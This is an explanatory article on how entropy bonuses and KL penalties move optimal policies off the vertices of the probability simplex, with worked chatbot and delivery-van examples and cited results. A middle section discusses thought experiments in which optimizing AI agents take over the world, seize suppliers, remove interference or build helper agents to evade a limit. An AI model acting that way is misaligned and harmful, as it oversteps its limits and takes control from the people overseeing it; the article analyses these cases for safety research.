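# Entropy and KL regularization: how far they keep optimal choices away from extremes

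## What are the boundary and the interior, and why do maximizers end at the boundary?

An optimizer that only maximizes expected reward picks whatever option has the highest. Entropy and KL regularization each add a term to its objective. An entropy bonus raises the objective when the optimizer's choice is more random, and a KL penalty lowers it when behaviour moves away from a reference pattern. Both are common in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, and developers often use a KL penalty when they train language models on human preferences. Both terms turn an all-or-nothing choice into a spread-out one, but it is less clear whether a spread-out choice is also a moderate one. Answering that question starts with some geometry.

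### Options, policies and the simplex

Suppose a company lets a program decide how its delivery van drives each day. The program can choose gentle, brisk or flat-out driving. Each of these is an option, meaning one complete thing the optimizer (here, the program) could do, and together they make up the option space. An option's features describe it. Gentle driving delivers 40 parcels a day with 2 hard stops, brisk driving delivers 50 parcels with 10 hard stops, and flat-out driving delivers 60 parcels with 60 hard stops. The company rewards the program only for parcels, so the parcel count is a scored feature and the number of hard stops is an unscored one.

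The program can draw the day's style at random. Its policy is the list of probabilities it uses for the draw, such as (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The set of all such lists is the probability simplex, which Peyré and Cuturi (2018) define in *Computational Optimal Transport* as the vectors of n nonnegative numbers that sum to 1. For three options, the simplex is a triangle. Each corner, or vertex, is a policy that always picks the same option, and each side contains the policies that never pick one particular option. The corners and sides make up the boundary. The rest is the interior, where every option has a positive probability. The same definitions apply with more options, but the simplex has more dimensions. For a language model that chooses among whole responses, it has an astronomical number of corners.

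Entropy measures how spread out a policy is:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

The entropy sum runs over all the options, and an option with probability 0 adds nothing. The quantity −ln p(x) is large for an unlikely option and zero for a certain one, so we can think of it as the surprise of drawing x, and of entropy as the average surprise. At a vertex, one option is certain, so the entropy is 0. With three options, entropy is highest when each has probability 1/3, where it equals ln 3, or about 1.10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) has an entropy of 1.03 nats.

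KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a policy p has moved from a base distribution p0:

KL(p‖p0) = Σ p(x) ln( p(x) / p0(x) )

The fraction inside the logarithm is the density ratio, the factor by which the new policy changes an option's probability. Suppose the company's human drivers chose among the three options with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). If the program switches to driving flat out every day, that option becomes five times as likely as before, and the divergence is ln 5, about 1.61 nats. Switching to gentle driving every day gives a divergence of only ln 2, about 0.69 nats, because the drivers already drove gently half the time.

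KL divergence is asymmetric. If the drivers had always driven flat out, any policy that sometimes drove gently would have infinite divergence from them, because p0 would give gentle driving zero probability. When the base distribution is uniform over n options, the divergence equals ln n − H(p), so staying close to the base is the same as keeping entropy high.

### Why some vertex is always optimal

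The policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) delivers 0.5 × 40 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 60 = 47 parcels a day on average. This expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so each percentage point moved from gentle to flat out adds 0.2 parcels, however many have already moved. Because the gain never shrinks, the program keeps moving probability until all of it is on flat out.

The general proof takes one line, because an average cannot exceed its largest term:

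Σ p(x) r(x) ≤ Σ p(x) max r = max r

No policy beats the reward of the best single option, and the vertex for that option attains it.

When options tie for best, some optimal policies are not at a vertex. If brisk driving also delivered 60 parcels, every mixture of brisk and flat-out driving would deliver 60, and a whole side of the triangle would be optimal. The theorem therefore guarantees only that at least one optimum is at a vertex. A policy in the interior can be optimal only if all the options earn the same reward.

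The argument works for any polytope, meaning a bounded region with flat faces, such as a triangle or a cube. Each point of a polytope is a weighted average of its vertices, so a linear objective's value at that point is the same weighted average of its values at the vertices. An average can't exceed its largest term, so no point has a higher value than the best vertex. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) defines a vertex as a point that is the only maximizer of at least one linear objective over the polytope.

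In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a program checks a language model's answer to, for example, a mathematics problem and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If each complete response counts as an option and there is no entropy term, a policy is optimal when it puts all its probability on correct responses. It can divide that probability among them in any way, because they all get the same reward. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) goes too far in concluding that any optimal policy in this setting puts all its probability on a single correct response. When the team trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on this kind of reward, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the spread of its confidence shrank. These results suggest movement toward a vertex, but they don't show that training reached one.

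### Decisions in sequence

Most systems choose more than once, and the standard model of repeated choice is the Markov decision process. At each step, an agent observes the current state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves, possibly at random, to a new state. A policy now gives a probability distribution over actions for each state. Expected reward is no longer linear in those probabilities, because the agent's actions in one state affect how often it visits the others.

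Average reward becomes linear again when a policy is described by its occupancy measure, which records the share of time the agent spends in each state taking each action. The average reward is the sum of these shares, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. The achievable occupancy measures form a polytope whose vertices correspond to the deterministic policies, those that take one fixed action in each state. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves this correspondence in both directions for problems that score the long-run average, provided that every policy leaves the system with a single set of states that it keeps revisiting.

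The triangle argument then applies too. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) uses it to prove that every Markov decision process has a deterministic optimal policy. Ties also work as before. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) shows that the optimal policies are the optimal deterministic ones and their mixtures.

The one real exception is an agent that sees only part of the state and has no memory. It may need randomness to do its best, as *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* also proves. For example, a robot might start at either end of a corridor of three cells, with the goal in the middle and two end cells that look identical. If it always goes left, it never reaches the goal from the left end, and if it always goes right, it never reaches it from the right end. If it tosses a coin at each step, it eventually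 reaches the goal from either end. This randomness helps the robot earn reward despite its limited view, and does not restrain its pursuit of the goal.

### Edge instantiation

The vertex theorem covers how an optimizer spreads its probability. A separate worry is that the option it chooses will be extreme in the ordinary sense of the word. Arbital's *Edge instantiation*, an entry in an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI alignment, hypothesizes that for most goals people might write down or teach to an advanced agent, the maximum lies at an edge of the solution space, at what people would regard as a "weird extreme".

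The Arbital entry's main example starts with Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who once proposed giving AI systems the goal of making humans smile, with pictures of smiling people as training data. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that such a system would fill the reachable universe with microscopic smiley faces. The score depends on the number of faces, and more faces fit if each is smaller, so maximizing the score makes them as small as possible. According to the entry, this happens because the search for the highest score systematically leads away from ordinary smiles, not because the word "smile" is vague. A random pick from everything that counts as a smile might well have been an ordinary one.

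This point draws on a comment by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, on Lanier's (2014) essay *The Myth Of AI*. In the comment, *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) wrote that when a system optimizes a function of n variables but the objective depends on only k of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable.

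The word "often" is needed in that sentence because an optimizer changes a variable its objective ignores only if that variable is linked to something the objective rewards. The van's hard stops rise from 2 to 60 because driving faster increases both parcels delivered and hard stops. If the program could also choose the van's colour, nothing would push it toward any particular colour.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with several attributes that people care about, only some of which increase the robot's reward. A shared constraint links the attributes, so raising one leaves less room for the others. They prove that if the optimization converges, every attribute missing from the reward converges to its minimum. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed room to raise a rewarded attribute,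 and get more reward, so the optimization would not have converged.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a content recommender with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four can sum to at most 100, and users value the plain sum. Suppose the recommender maximizes only the first two, weighted equally, and no attribute can fall below zero. Ad revenue and engagement quality then each end at √50, about 7.07, while diversity and well-being end at 0 because they don't count toward the score. Neither scored attribute reaches its own maximum of 10, because raising one leaves less room for the other. The users get 14.1 in total, whereas an even split of 5 each would have given them 20. An attribute at its floor isn't always a disaster, though, and the paper notes that the end point "may not even be suboptimal". How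 bad it is depends on how low the floor is and what people would have given up for more of that attribute.

*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that Russell's remark can apply even to modest goals, though it grants that the remark is not immediately obvious. Its example is an AI that makes widgets. Conventional methods yield 10 widgets, efficient ones yield 15, and taking over the world yields 10^60. An AI told to make as many as possible would take over the world, while one told to make 15 seems to need only the efficient method. But output is noisy. If the AI loses points according to the squared distance from 15, its expected loss is the squared error of the average plus the variance. Sensible production methods can bring the average to 15, but the AI still has reason to push the variance to an extreme low by building spare capacity,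 taking control of its suppliers and removing whatever might interfere.

Arbital makes the same point with the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. An agent that scores higher for more water in a cauldron floods the workshop. If it is forbidden to move more than 50 kilograms, it builds other agents to move the rest. If it instead scores 1 for at least four buckets and 0 otherwise, it keeps refilling the cauldron to raise the chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. These are thought experiments, and the entry presents its claim as a hypothesis about advanced agents. They do show that removing one extreme option, or capping the score, need not make an ordinary option the best one left.

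The entry lists few ways to avoid this. One is a goal that includes everything people care about. Another is an aversion to large impacts of any kind. A third is mild optimization, a family of designs meant to pursue a goal without pushing anything to an extreme. Entropy bonuses and KL penalties look like natural candidates for mild optimization, because they are meant to keep the optimizer away from the vertex.

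### Two boundaries

But the vertex is a corner of the simplex of policies, which is a different boundary from the edge of the option space where the microscopic smiley faces lie.

Suppose the van program chooses among 161 top speeds, the whole numbers from 20 to 180 km/h, instead of three driving styles. One policy puts 99% of its probability evenly on the speeds from 175 to 180 and spreads the last 1% evenly over the other 155. This policy is in the interior of the simplex because every speed has a positive probability. Its entropy is about 1.88 nats, more than any policy over three driving styles could have. Yet on 99 days out of 100 the van runs within 5 km/h of its limit. Moving the 99% to the speeds from 95 to 100 leaves the entropy unchanged, because entropy depends only on the probabilities. KL divergence also depends on which speeds get the probability, but only through the base distribution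 p0. If p0 gives each speed from 175 to 180 the same probability as the corresponding speed from 95 to 100, the two policies have the same divergence from p0.

Conversely, a program that drives at 90 km/h every day is at a vertex, with zero entropy, yet its speed is moderate. This policy is optimal if the reward peaks at 90. The vertex theorem holds for every reward because expected reward is always linear in the probabilities. The optimal speed is extreme only if the reward has some further property, such as increasing all the way to the limit.

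*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes an optimizer that always stays in the interior. It follows a Gibbs distribution, in which the probability of a state grows exponentially with its score, and a parameter sets how much optimizing power it applies. Every state keeps some probability at every power, but the best-scoring states take nearly all of it as the power increases. In one example, a railway junction has two switches, and two trains collide if both switches turn. Humans value the four possible combinations at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for the crash, 0. The agent's values are the same except that it values the crash at 1. Starting from equal probabilities, the crash has a probability of about 31% at power 1 and about 70% at power 10, though both policies are interior.

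An entropy bonus or a KL penalty has to restrain both the policy's probabilities and the features of the options the policy draws. It acts on the probabilities, and proving that it keeps them away from extremes doesn't show how far, if at all, it also restrains the features, especially those that the reward doesn't score.

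## How does an entropy bonus or KL penalty move the optimum inside?

The van program shifted all its probability to driving at full speed because the gain from shifting more never shrank. An entropy bonus or a KL penalty makes that gain shrink as more probability shifts. The optimizer stops where shifting more would no longer improve the objective, a point given by an exact formula.

Suppose a shop's chatbot answers complaints with one of three replies. Customers rate "Sorry, here is a refund" at 1, "Sorry, here is a voucher" at 0.8 and "No refunds" at 0. Before any training on the ratings, the chatbot gives these replies with probabilities 0.01, 0.49 and 0.50, which make up the base distribution p0.

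### Deriving the Gibbs distribution

Under a KL penalty, the optimizer maximizes

J(p) = Σ p(x) r(x) − β Σ p(x) ln( p(x) / p0(x) )

over all policies whose probabilities sum to 1. The temperature β is a positive number that sets the price of each nat of divergence.

A Lagrange multiplier takes care of the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1. We subtract λ(Σ p(x) − 1) from the objective, treat each p(x) as free, and set the derivative with respect to it to zero:

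r(x) − β ln( p(x) / p0(x) ) − β − λ = 0

Everything before λ is the option's marginal value, the rate at which the objective rises as x gains probability. At the optimum, all the options have the same marginal value, λ. If two options had different marginal values, moving a little probability from the option with the lower value to the one with the higher value would raise the objective.

Solving for p(x) gives

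p(x) = p0(x) exp( r(x)/β ) × exp( −1 − λ/β )

The last factor is the same for every option, so it only scales the probabilities until they sum to 1. Writing it as 1/Z gives the Gibbs distribution:

p*(x) = p0(x) exp( r(x)/β ) / Z, where Z = Σ p0(y) exp( r(y)/β )

At β = 1, the chatbot's three weights are 0.01 × e = 0.027, 0.49 × e^0.8 = 1.091 and 0.50 × 1 = 0.500. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1.618, gives the probabilities in the last column. The table also shows the result for a uniform base.

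| Reply | Rating | Optimum from a uniform base | Chatbot's base | Optimum from the chatbot's base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 1 | 0.457 | 0.01 | 0.017 |
| Voucher | 0.8 | 0.374 | 0.49 | 0.674 |
| No refunds | 0 | 0.168 | 0.50 | 0.309 |

Both optima are in the interior, but they are very different policies. The refund is the most common reply with a uniform base policy, but it stays below 2% of replies with the chatbot's own base policy. This is because the chatbot's base almost never offered a refund, even though customers like it best.

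Dividing the formula for one option by the formula for another removes Z:

p*(x) / p*(y) = ( p0(x) / p0(y) ) × exp( (r(x) − r(y)) / β )

The refund's rating is 0.2 higher than the voucher's, which multiplies the ratio of refunds to vouchers by e^0.2, or about 1.22. The chatbot used to offer 49 vouchers for every refund, and now it offers about 40. Adding 10 points to every rating would change nothing, because only the differences between ratings matter. Doubling every rating would have the same effect as halving β.

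Under a KL penalty, equally good options keep the ratio they had under the base only if the rest of the objective also treats them as equal. Standard reinforcement learning does this for options with equal rewards. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) contrasts it with a training method in which a copy of the language model is given one correct answer and then grades other answers. That method's optimum also multiplies the base by an exponential, but the exponent measures how much more likely an answer is under the copy that was given the sample. Answers that resemble common correct ones therefore gain on rarer answers that are just as correct. In a simulation with 100 actions, including two separate blocks of 25 that earned the same reward, standard reinforcement learning kept both blocks in use at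 every positive KL weight tested, while the self-grading method collapsed onto one block at every weight.

### Why there is only one optimum

Setting derivatives to zero finds a candidate, which might not be the maximum. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, settles the matter with a short piece of algebra. Taking logarithms of the Gibbs formula gives r(x) = β ln( p*(x)/p0(x) ) + β ln Z. Substituting this for r(x) in the objective, the p0 terms cancel and leave

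J(p) = β ln Z − β KL(p‖p*)

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Every other policy therefore scores lower than p*, by exactly β times its divergence from p*. A tie between options no longer makes a whole side of policies equally good, as it did for the van.

For the chatbot, β ln Z is 0.481. A chatbot that always gives refunds has an average rating of 1 but incurs a penalty of ln 100, about 4.61, so it scores −3.61. One that always gives vouchers scores 0.087, and one whose behavior is unchanged scores 0.402, its old average rating.

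### Why no option's probability reaches zero

The Gibbs formula multiplies p0(x) by an exponential, which is always positive, so any option the base allows keeps some probability. This happens because the derivative of the penalty term p ln(p/p0) is ln(p/p0) + 1, which falls to minus infinity as p approaches zero. The option's marginal value therefore rises to plus infinity, so shifting a small enough amount of probability to it from other options raises the objective, however low its reward, as long as that reward is finite.

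An entropy bonus has an infinite slope at zero probability. Suppose that β is 1 and the chatbot always gives refunds. Moving 0.1% of the probability to "No refunds" lowers the average rating by 0.001 and adds about 0.0079 nats of entropy, so the move raises the objective. At β = 0.01, the added entropy contributes only 0.000079, so the same move lowers the objective. A move still raises it if the probability moved is below about 1 in 10^43. An interior solution can therefore be extremely close to a vertex.

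The argument assumes that the optimizer can set every option's probability separately. A neural network produces all its probabilities from one set of parameters, and an edge of the parameter range is not always an edge of the simplex. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) studies a model that mixes an old behaviour with a new, better-rewarded one and can adjust only the mixing weight. If the two behaviours never produce the same output, any positive KL penalty keeps some weight on the old one. If each behaviour is a bell curve and the curves overlap, a penalty below a certain threshold leaves the old one with a weight of exactly zero. This happens because the new curve already gives every output some probability, so the divergence and its slope both stay finite at zero weight.

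That result concerns an objective that takes the logarithm of the average exponentiated reward, but the finite slope would have the same effect with an ordinary average. Even at zero weight, every output has a positive probability, but the penalty does not protect a behaviour, meaning a recognizable cluster of outputs.

Real training may also fall short of the optimum, and developers sometimes omit the KL penalty. Nicolicioiu and colleagues still treat the penalized optimum as a reasonable model of such runs, because training starts at the base model and usually stops before it converges. This approximation is plausible, but without the penalty, the objective does not keep the policy near its starting point if training continues.

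### The choice of base

An entropy bonus has the same optimum as a KL penalty toward the uniform distribution, because H(p) and −KL(p‖uniform) differ only by the constant ln n. The uniform column of the table therefore also gives the optimum under an entropy bonus with β = 1. Zhang proves more generally that multiplying all the reference weights by the same positive number adds a constant to the objective and leaves the optimum unchanged. An entropy bonus is the case where every option has a reference weight of 1.

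This equivalence holds for a fixed list of options. Suppose the shop adds a second wording of the refusal, "We don't do refunds", which customers also rate at 0. Under an entropy bonus, the chatbot's total probability of refusing rises from 16.8% to 28.8%, only because refusals now take up two places on the list. Under a KL penalty, the total stays at 30.9% if the base splits its old 50% between the two wordings, in any proportion. A designer who uses an entropy bonus therefore also chooses a base distribution by how they list the options.

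An option with zero base probability keeps zero probability at any β and any finite reward, because the Gibbs formula multiplies its reward term by zero. If the base never offers a refund, the optimum never does either, so the solution is interior only among the replies the base offers. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan draw the same conclusion for their two behaviours when the behaviours share no outputs. The tilt can change the weight of each behaviour, but it cannot restore one whose probability has fallen to zero in the reference model.

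This can guard against a harmful option, but only if the base gives that option a probability of exactly zero. A language model normally gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) some probability, so its zeros usually come from extra rules, such as sampling only from the most likely tokens.

### The Bayesian reading

The Gibbs formula has the same form as Bayes's rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and then rescales. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the base model as the prior and exp(r(x)/β) as the evidence. The optimum is then the posterior, and training is a way to approximate it. Raising the penalized objective is the same as reducing the policy's divergence from the posterior, because J(p) = β ln Z − β KL(p‖p*). Statisticians call this kind of approximation variational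 inference.

On this view, the KL penalty helps define the goal. Korbak and colleagues point out that plain reward maximization would make a language model repeat its best-scoring text, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. People want a range of good text, and the posterior provides it by keeping much of the base model's variety. This view also separates choosing which distribution to aim for from choosing how to get close to it, and either choice can go wrong without the other.

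However, the evidence here comes from the designer's decision to exponentiate the ratings and choice of β. Nobody observed anything that makes a refund e times as probable as a refusal. Korbak and colleagues mention other choices, such as removing every text that contains a curse word and keeping the rest in their original proportions. That posterior gives the removed texts a probability of exactly zero, so a Bayesian target need not be interior. Korbak and colleagues also concede that their account gives little guidance on settings such as β.

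In the Bayesian reading, if the chatbot takes its new policy as the base and trains on the same ratings again at β = 1, it counts the same evidence twice. The probabilities become 0.025, 0.809 and 0.167, exactly what a single round at β = 0.5 would have given from the original base. In general, k exact rounds at β, each starting from the last result, equal one round at β/k. Methods like Zhang's measure divergence from a recent version of the model, the one that generated the training data, so their penalty limits each step but not the total distance travelled.

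### Penalties that allow exact zeros

Other penalties also discourage an all-or-nothing choice but let some options drop out. Suppose the shop replaces the KL penalty with half the sum of the squared probabilities:

J(p) = Σ p(x) r(x) − ½ Σ p(x)²

An option's marginal value is now r(x) − p(x). Setting it to the same λ for all three replies gives probabilities of 0.733, 0.533 and −0.267, which sum to 1, but a probability can't be negative. The optimum therefore gives "No refunds" a probability of exactly 0, the refund 0.6 and the voucher 0.4. The refund and voucher both have a marginal value of 0.4, while "No refunds" has a marginal value of 0, so moving any probability to it would lower the objective.

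Machine-learning researchers call this rule for turning scores into probabilities sparsemax. The best reply no longer gets all the probability, but the solution is still on a side of the triangle, where one reply gets none. A heavier penalty can move the solution inside, and with these ratings it does so once the weight on the quadratic penalty exceeds 1.8. At a weight of 2, the three replies get probabilities of 0.533, 0.433 and 0.033.

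Whether a penalty keeps every option's probability above zero depends on its slope at zero. Many penalties have the form β Σ p0(x) f( p(x)/p0(x) ), where p0 is the base distribution and f is a smooth convex function. KL divergence uses f(t) = t ln t. An option's marginal value is r(x) − β f′( p(x)/p0(x) ), and at the optimum all options with positive probability share the same marginal value, λ. If f′ falls to minus infinity at zero, every option with p0(x) > 0 has positive probability at the optimum, for any finite rewards and any positive β. If f′(0) is finite, an option gets exactly zero probability whenever r(x) is at or below λ + β f′(0), which happens when the gap in reward is large enough.

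Belousov and Peters (2019), in *Entropic Regularization of Markov Decision Processes*, work this out for the α-divergences, a family of penalties indexed by a single number α. The slope is (t^(α−1) − 1)/(α − 1), which becomes ln t, the KL case, when α is 1. For α up to 1, the slope falls to minus infinity at zero. For α above 1, it falls only to −1/(α − 1), so the optimum can give some actions a probability of exactly zero. The quadratic penalty corresponds to α = 2. When the base is uniform, these penalties are versions of Tsallis entropy, a generalization of ordinary entropy. Belousov and Peters note that several papers use Tsallis entropy to discard actions from very long lists.

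They also tested the family on repeated choices, using each round's policy as the next round's base. In a problem with ten actions of unknown value, penalties with α above 1 gave bad actions zero probability, while α of 1 or less left them a small chance. In simple grid worlds, when early estimates undervalued a good action, a penalty with α above 1 could set its probability to zero, and the agent never recovered because the next round's base ruled the action out. The most reliable penalties had α between 0 and 1.

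At strongly negative α, nearly all the probability went to the best action and the other actions split the remainder equally, so these policies are interior but almost deterministic.

### Choices made in sequence

A real chatbot writes its reply one token at a time, so its policy consists of many small choices. The Gibbs formula still applies to each of them, provided that an action's reward is replaced by its value for everything that follows. Let V(s) be the most the agent can expect from state s onward, counting future rewards and subtracting future KL penalties. Let Q(s,a) be the same quantity once the agent has chosen action a. Then

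Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + average of V(s′) over the possible next states s′

V(s) = β ln Σ p0(a|s) exp( Q(s,a)/β )

p*(a|s) = p0(a|s) exp( (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / β )

The second line is the soft Bellman equation. It replaces the ordinary Bellman equation's maximum of Q over the actions with a smoothed maximum, which lies between the base policy's average Q and the highest Q. This smoothed maximum is the β ln Z from before, computed separately in every state. Zhang derives the system for tasks that give a reward only at the end, and warns against putting the ordinary, unpenalized Q into the exponential, because that leaves out the penalty for future divergence.

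We solve the equations backward from the end. Suppose the chatbot first chooses between "Sorry" and "No", with a base probability of 0.5 each. After "Sorry", the base continues with the refund 2% of the time and the voucher 98% of the time. At β = 1, the value of saying "Sorry" is ln(0.02 × e + 0.98 × e^0.8), about 0.804, and the value of saying "No" is 0. The optimal policy therefore starts with "Sorry" 69.1% of the time and then gives a refund in 2.43% of those cases. The probability of the whole refund reply is the product, 0.017, which matches the one-step formula.

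The two calculations agree because nothing random happens between the chatbot's choices. In a random environment, they can disagree if the Gibbs formula is applied to whole trajectories, which are complete runs of states, actions and outcomes. The formula multiplies each trajectory's probability by exp(total reward/β). Zhang gives a minimal example in which an agent has only one available action, after which a fair coin decides whether the reward is 1 or 0. The only possible policy has an expected reward of 0.5 and no divergence from the base. Yet reweighting the trajectories at β = 1 raises the probability of the winning run from 50% to 73%, and the formula β ln Z gives a value of 0.62. No policy can achieve this value, because the agent can't change the odds of the coin. The soft Bellman equation correctly gives 0.5 because it averages over the coin before it exponentiates.

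With a second action, the mistake changes behaviour. Suppose the agent can instead take a certain reward of 0.55, and the base picks the coin or the certain reward with equal probability. At β = 0.1, the soft Bellman equation gives a policy that takes the certain reward 62% of the time. Tilting the trajectories and copying the resulting action frequencies would give an agent that picks the coin 98% of the time, although the coin pays less on average. The tilt gives enormous weight to the runs in which the coin came up well, even though the agent can't control how it lands.

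Belousov and Peters avoid the error differently, by penalizing changes in the occupancy measure and requiring the measure to be consistent with the environment's transition probabilities. This constraint has a Lagrange multiplier for each state, which plays the role of V(s) in the solution.

When a language model only writes text, the environment adds no randomness, so a policy can match the tilted distribution over whole responses. This can fail when the model also calls tools whose results vary, such as a search engine. Zhang points out that the tilted distribution over complete runs may then make favourable tool results more likely than they really are, in which case no policy can match it.

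## How close to the vertex does the optimum stay?

As β falls, the chatbot's optimum moves toward a vertex, though it never gets there. From a uniform base, the Gibbs formula gives these probabilities:

| β | Refund (rated 1) | Voucher (0.8) | No refunds (0) | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.457 | 0.374 | 0.168 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.00004 | 0.37 |
| 0.01 | 0.999999998 | 0.000000002 | 4 × 10^−44 | 0.00000004 |

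At β = 0.01, a shop that sent a million replies a day would offer a voucher about once every 16 months. The policy is in the interior, but customers would almost never see it act differently from one at the vertex.

### The log-odds rule

Taking the logarithm of the ratio between two options' Gibbs probabilities gives a sum:

ln( p*(x) / p*(y) ) = ln( p0(x) / p0(y) ) + ( r(x) − r(y) ) / β

The log odds between two options are therefore their base log odds plus the reward gap divided by β. Only the second term depends on β, and it grows without limit as β falls toward zero.

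The chatbot's own base gives 49 vouchers for every refund, so the log odds of a refund against a voucher start at −3.89. At β = 0.2, the reward gap adds only 1 to these log odds, and since refusals have almost disappeared, 93% of replies are vouchers. At β = 0.01, the gap adds 20, and the chatbot offers about ten million refunds for every voucher. Lowering β first moves the policy close to the voucher vertex, then across to the refund vertex. Refunds and vouchers are equally likely when the two terms cancel, at β = 0.2/3.89, or about 0.051.

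*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of crossing in a simulation with 100 options. One group of good options had a reward of 0.75 and a base log probability of about −4.05. A better but rarer group had a reward of 1 and a base log probability of about −5.95. The rule predicts that the optimum switches from the common group to the better one at a β of about 0.132. The trained policies favoured the common group at β = 0.15 and the better one at β = 0.10.

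Some training methods combine a KL penalty of weight β with an entropy bonus of weight η. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum is then proportional to p0(x)^(β/(β+η)) × exp(r(x)/(β+η)). The entropy bonus both flattens the base distribution p0 and weakens the effect of reward. With both weights at 0.05, the chatbot's base preference for vouchers counts as 7 to 1 instead of 49 to 1, and refunds are slightly more likely than vouchers.

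### How fast the optimum approaches the vertex

The chatbot's move toward the vertex is an example of a general result about linear programs, which maximize or minimize a linear objective over a region with flat faces. According to Weed's *An explicit analysis of the entropic penalty in linear programming* (2018), Cominetti and San Martín proved in *Asymptotic analysis of the exponential penalty trajectory in linear programming* (1994) that the penalized solution approaches an optimal one exponentially fast. Their proof covers the limit but doesn't establish how close the solution is at any particular β.

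Weed supplies that bound for every linear program with a bounded region. Let Δ be the gap in value between the best vertex and the next best, R the largest sum of coordinates anywhere in the region, and S the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in it. The shortfall, meaning the value lost compared with the best vertex, satisfies

shortfall ≤ Δ exp( 1 + S/R − Δ/(βR) ), once β ≤ Δ/(R + S)

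On the probability simplex with n options, R is 1 and S is ln n, so the bound becomes Δ × e × n × exp(−Δ/β). For the chatbot at β = 0.01, the bound on the shortfall is about 3.4 billionths of a rating point, and the true shortfall is about 0.4 billionths. The distance from the solution to the set of optimal policies shrinks at the same exponential rate.

The condition on β matters when there are many options. In Weed's example, one option is best and the other n − 1 are all worse by the same amount Δ, and the penalized solution stays far from the best option until β falls to about Δ/ln n. With a million options and a gap of 1, the best option has a probability of only 2.2% at β = 0.1, but 99.8% at β = 0.05. A language model with a 50,000-token vocabulary has so many possible 100-token responses that, under an entropy bonus, a single correct one would reach 50% only at a β of about 0.0009.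 Under a KL penalty, the required β depends instead on the base model's odds against a correct response, which are usually far less extreme.

Exponential convergence also requires a gap between the best reward and the second-best. If the van program could choose any top speed between 20 and 180 km/h, with a reward rising steadily from 0 to 1, there would be no such gap, because for any speed below 180 km/h there is another closer to it. An entropy bonus with β = 0.01 would then leave the average speed 1.6 km/h below 180, and halving β would halve that distance. Weed notes that this slower rate is the best that can be guaranteed in an infinite-dimensional version of the problem.

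GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for the reversed penalty, KL(p0‖p), as βp0(x)/(Λ − r(x)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. At low β, a worse option's probability therefore falls only about in proportion to β, rather than exponentially. With a uniform base and β = 0.01, the chatbot would still offer vouchers in 1.6% of replies and refuse in 0.3%. That is about eight million times as many vouchers as under the usual penalty, though 98% of replies are still refunds.

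### Ties and near-ties

Suppose the shop adds an offer to exchange the product, which customers rate at 1, the same as a refund. Suppose also that the base policy offers exchanges four times as often as refunds. Because the ratings are equal, exchanges stay four times as common at every β. As β falls toward zero, the lower-rated replies disappear and the policy approaches 80% exchanges and 20% refunds, which is on a side of the simplex and well away from any vertex.

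*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) calls this limit the filtered model. It keeps only the best-scoring options and rescales their base probabilities to sum to 1.

When a checker scores each answer as 1 or 0, the optimum's accuracy has a simple formula. If the base is right with probability A, the optimum is right with probability

A e^(1/β) / (1 − A + A e^(1/β))

If the base is right 35% of the time, the optimum is right 98.8% of the time at β = 0.2. At β = 0.02, its error rate is about 4 in 10^22. But the optimum's divergence from the base never exceeds −ln A, where A is the base's accuracy, because it keeps the base's whole range of correct answers. Here that limit is about 1.05 nats.

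Near-ties behave like ties until β falls to about the size of the gap. If customers rated the exchange at 0.999 and the base were uniform, the refund would still get only 52% at β = 0.01. Weed's Δ would be 0.001 here, so his main bound wouldn't apply at this β. For such cases, he also proves a version that groups all vertices within a chosen distance of the best and measures the gap from that group to the rest.

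### Does a positive probability rule out collapse?

Mode collapse occurs when a model that could give many good answers gives only one or a few. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, argue that KL and entropy terms prevent it. They train one model to insert errors into mathematical solutions and another to detect them, and include both terms in each model's objective. In an appendix, they prove that the Gibbs optimum gives every option a positive probability if the base does, and conclude that the error-writing model "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution".

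GX-Chen and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. They call a solution diverse only if all high-reward options have high probability, and show that common settings produce an optimum that isn't diverse in this sense. With those settings, even a perfect optimizer would give repetitive answers, because the objective rewards repetition.

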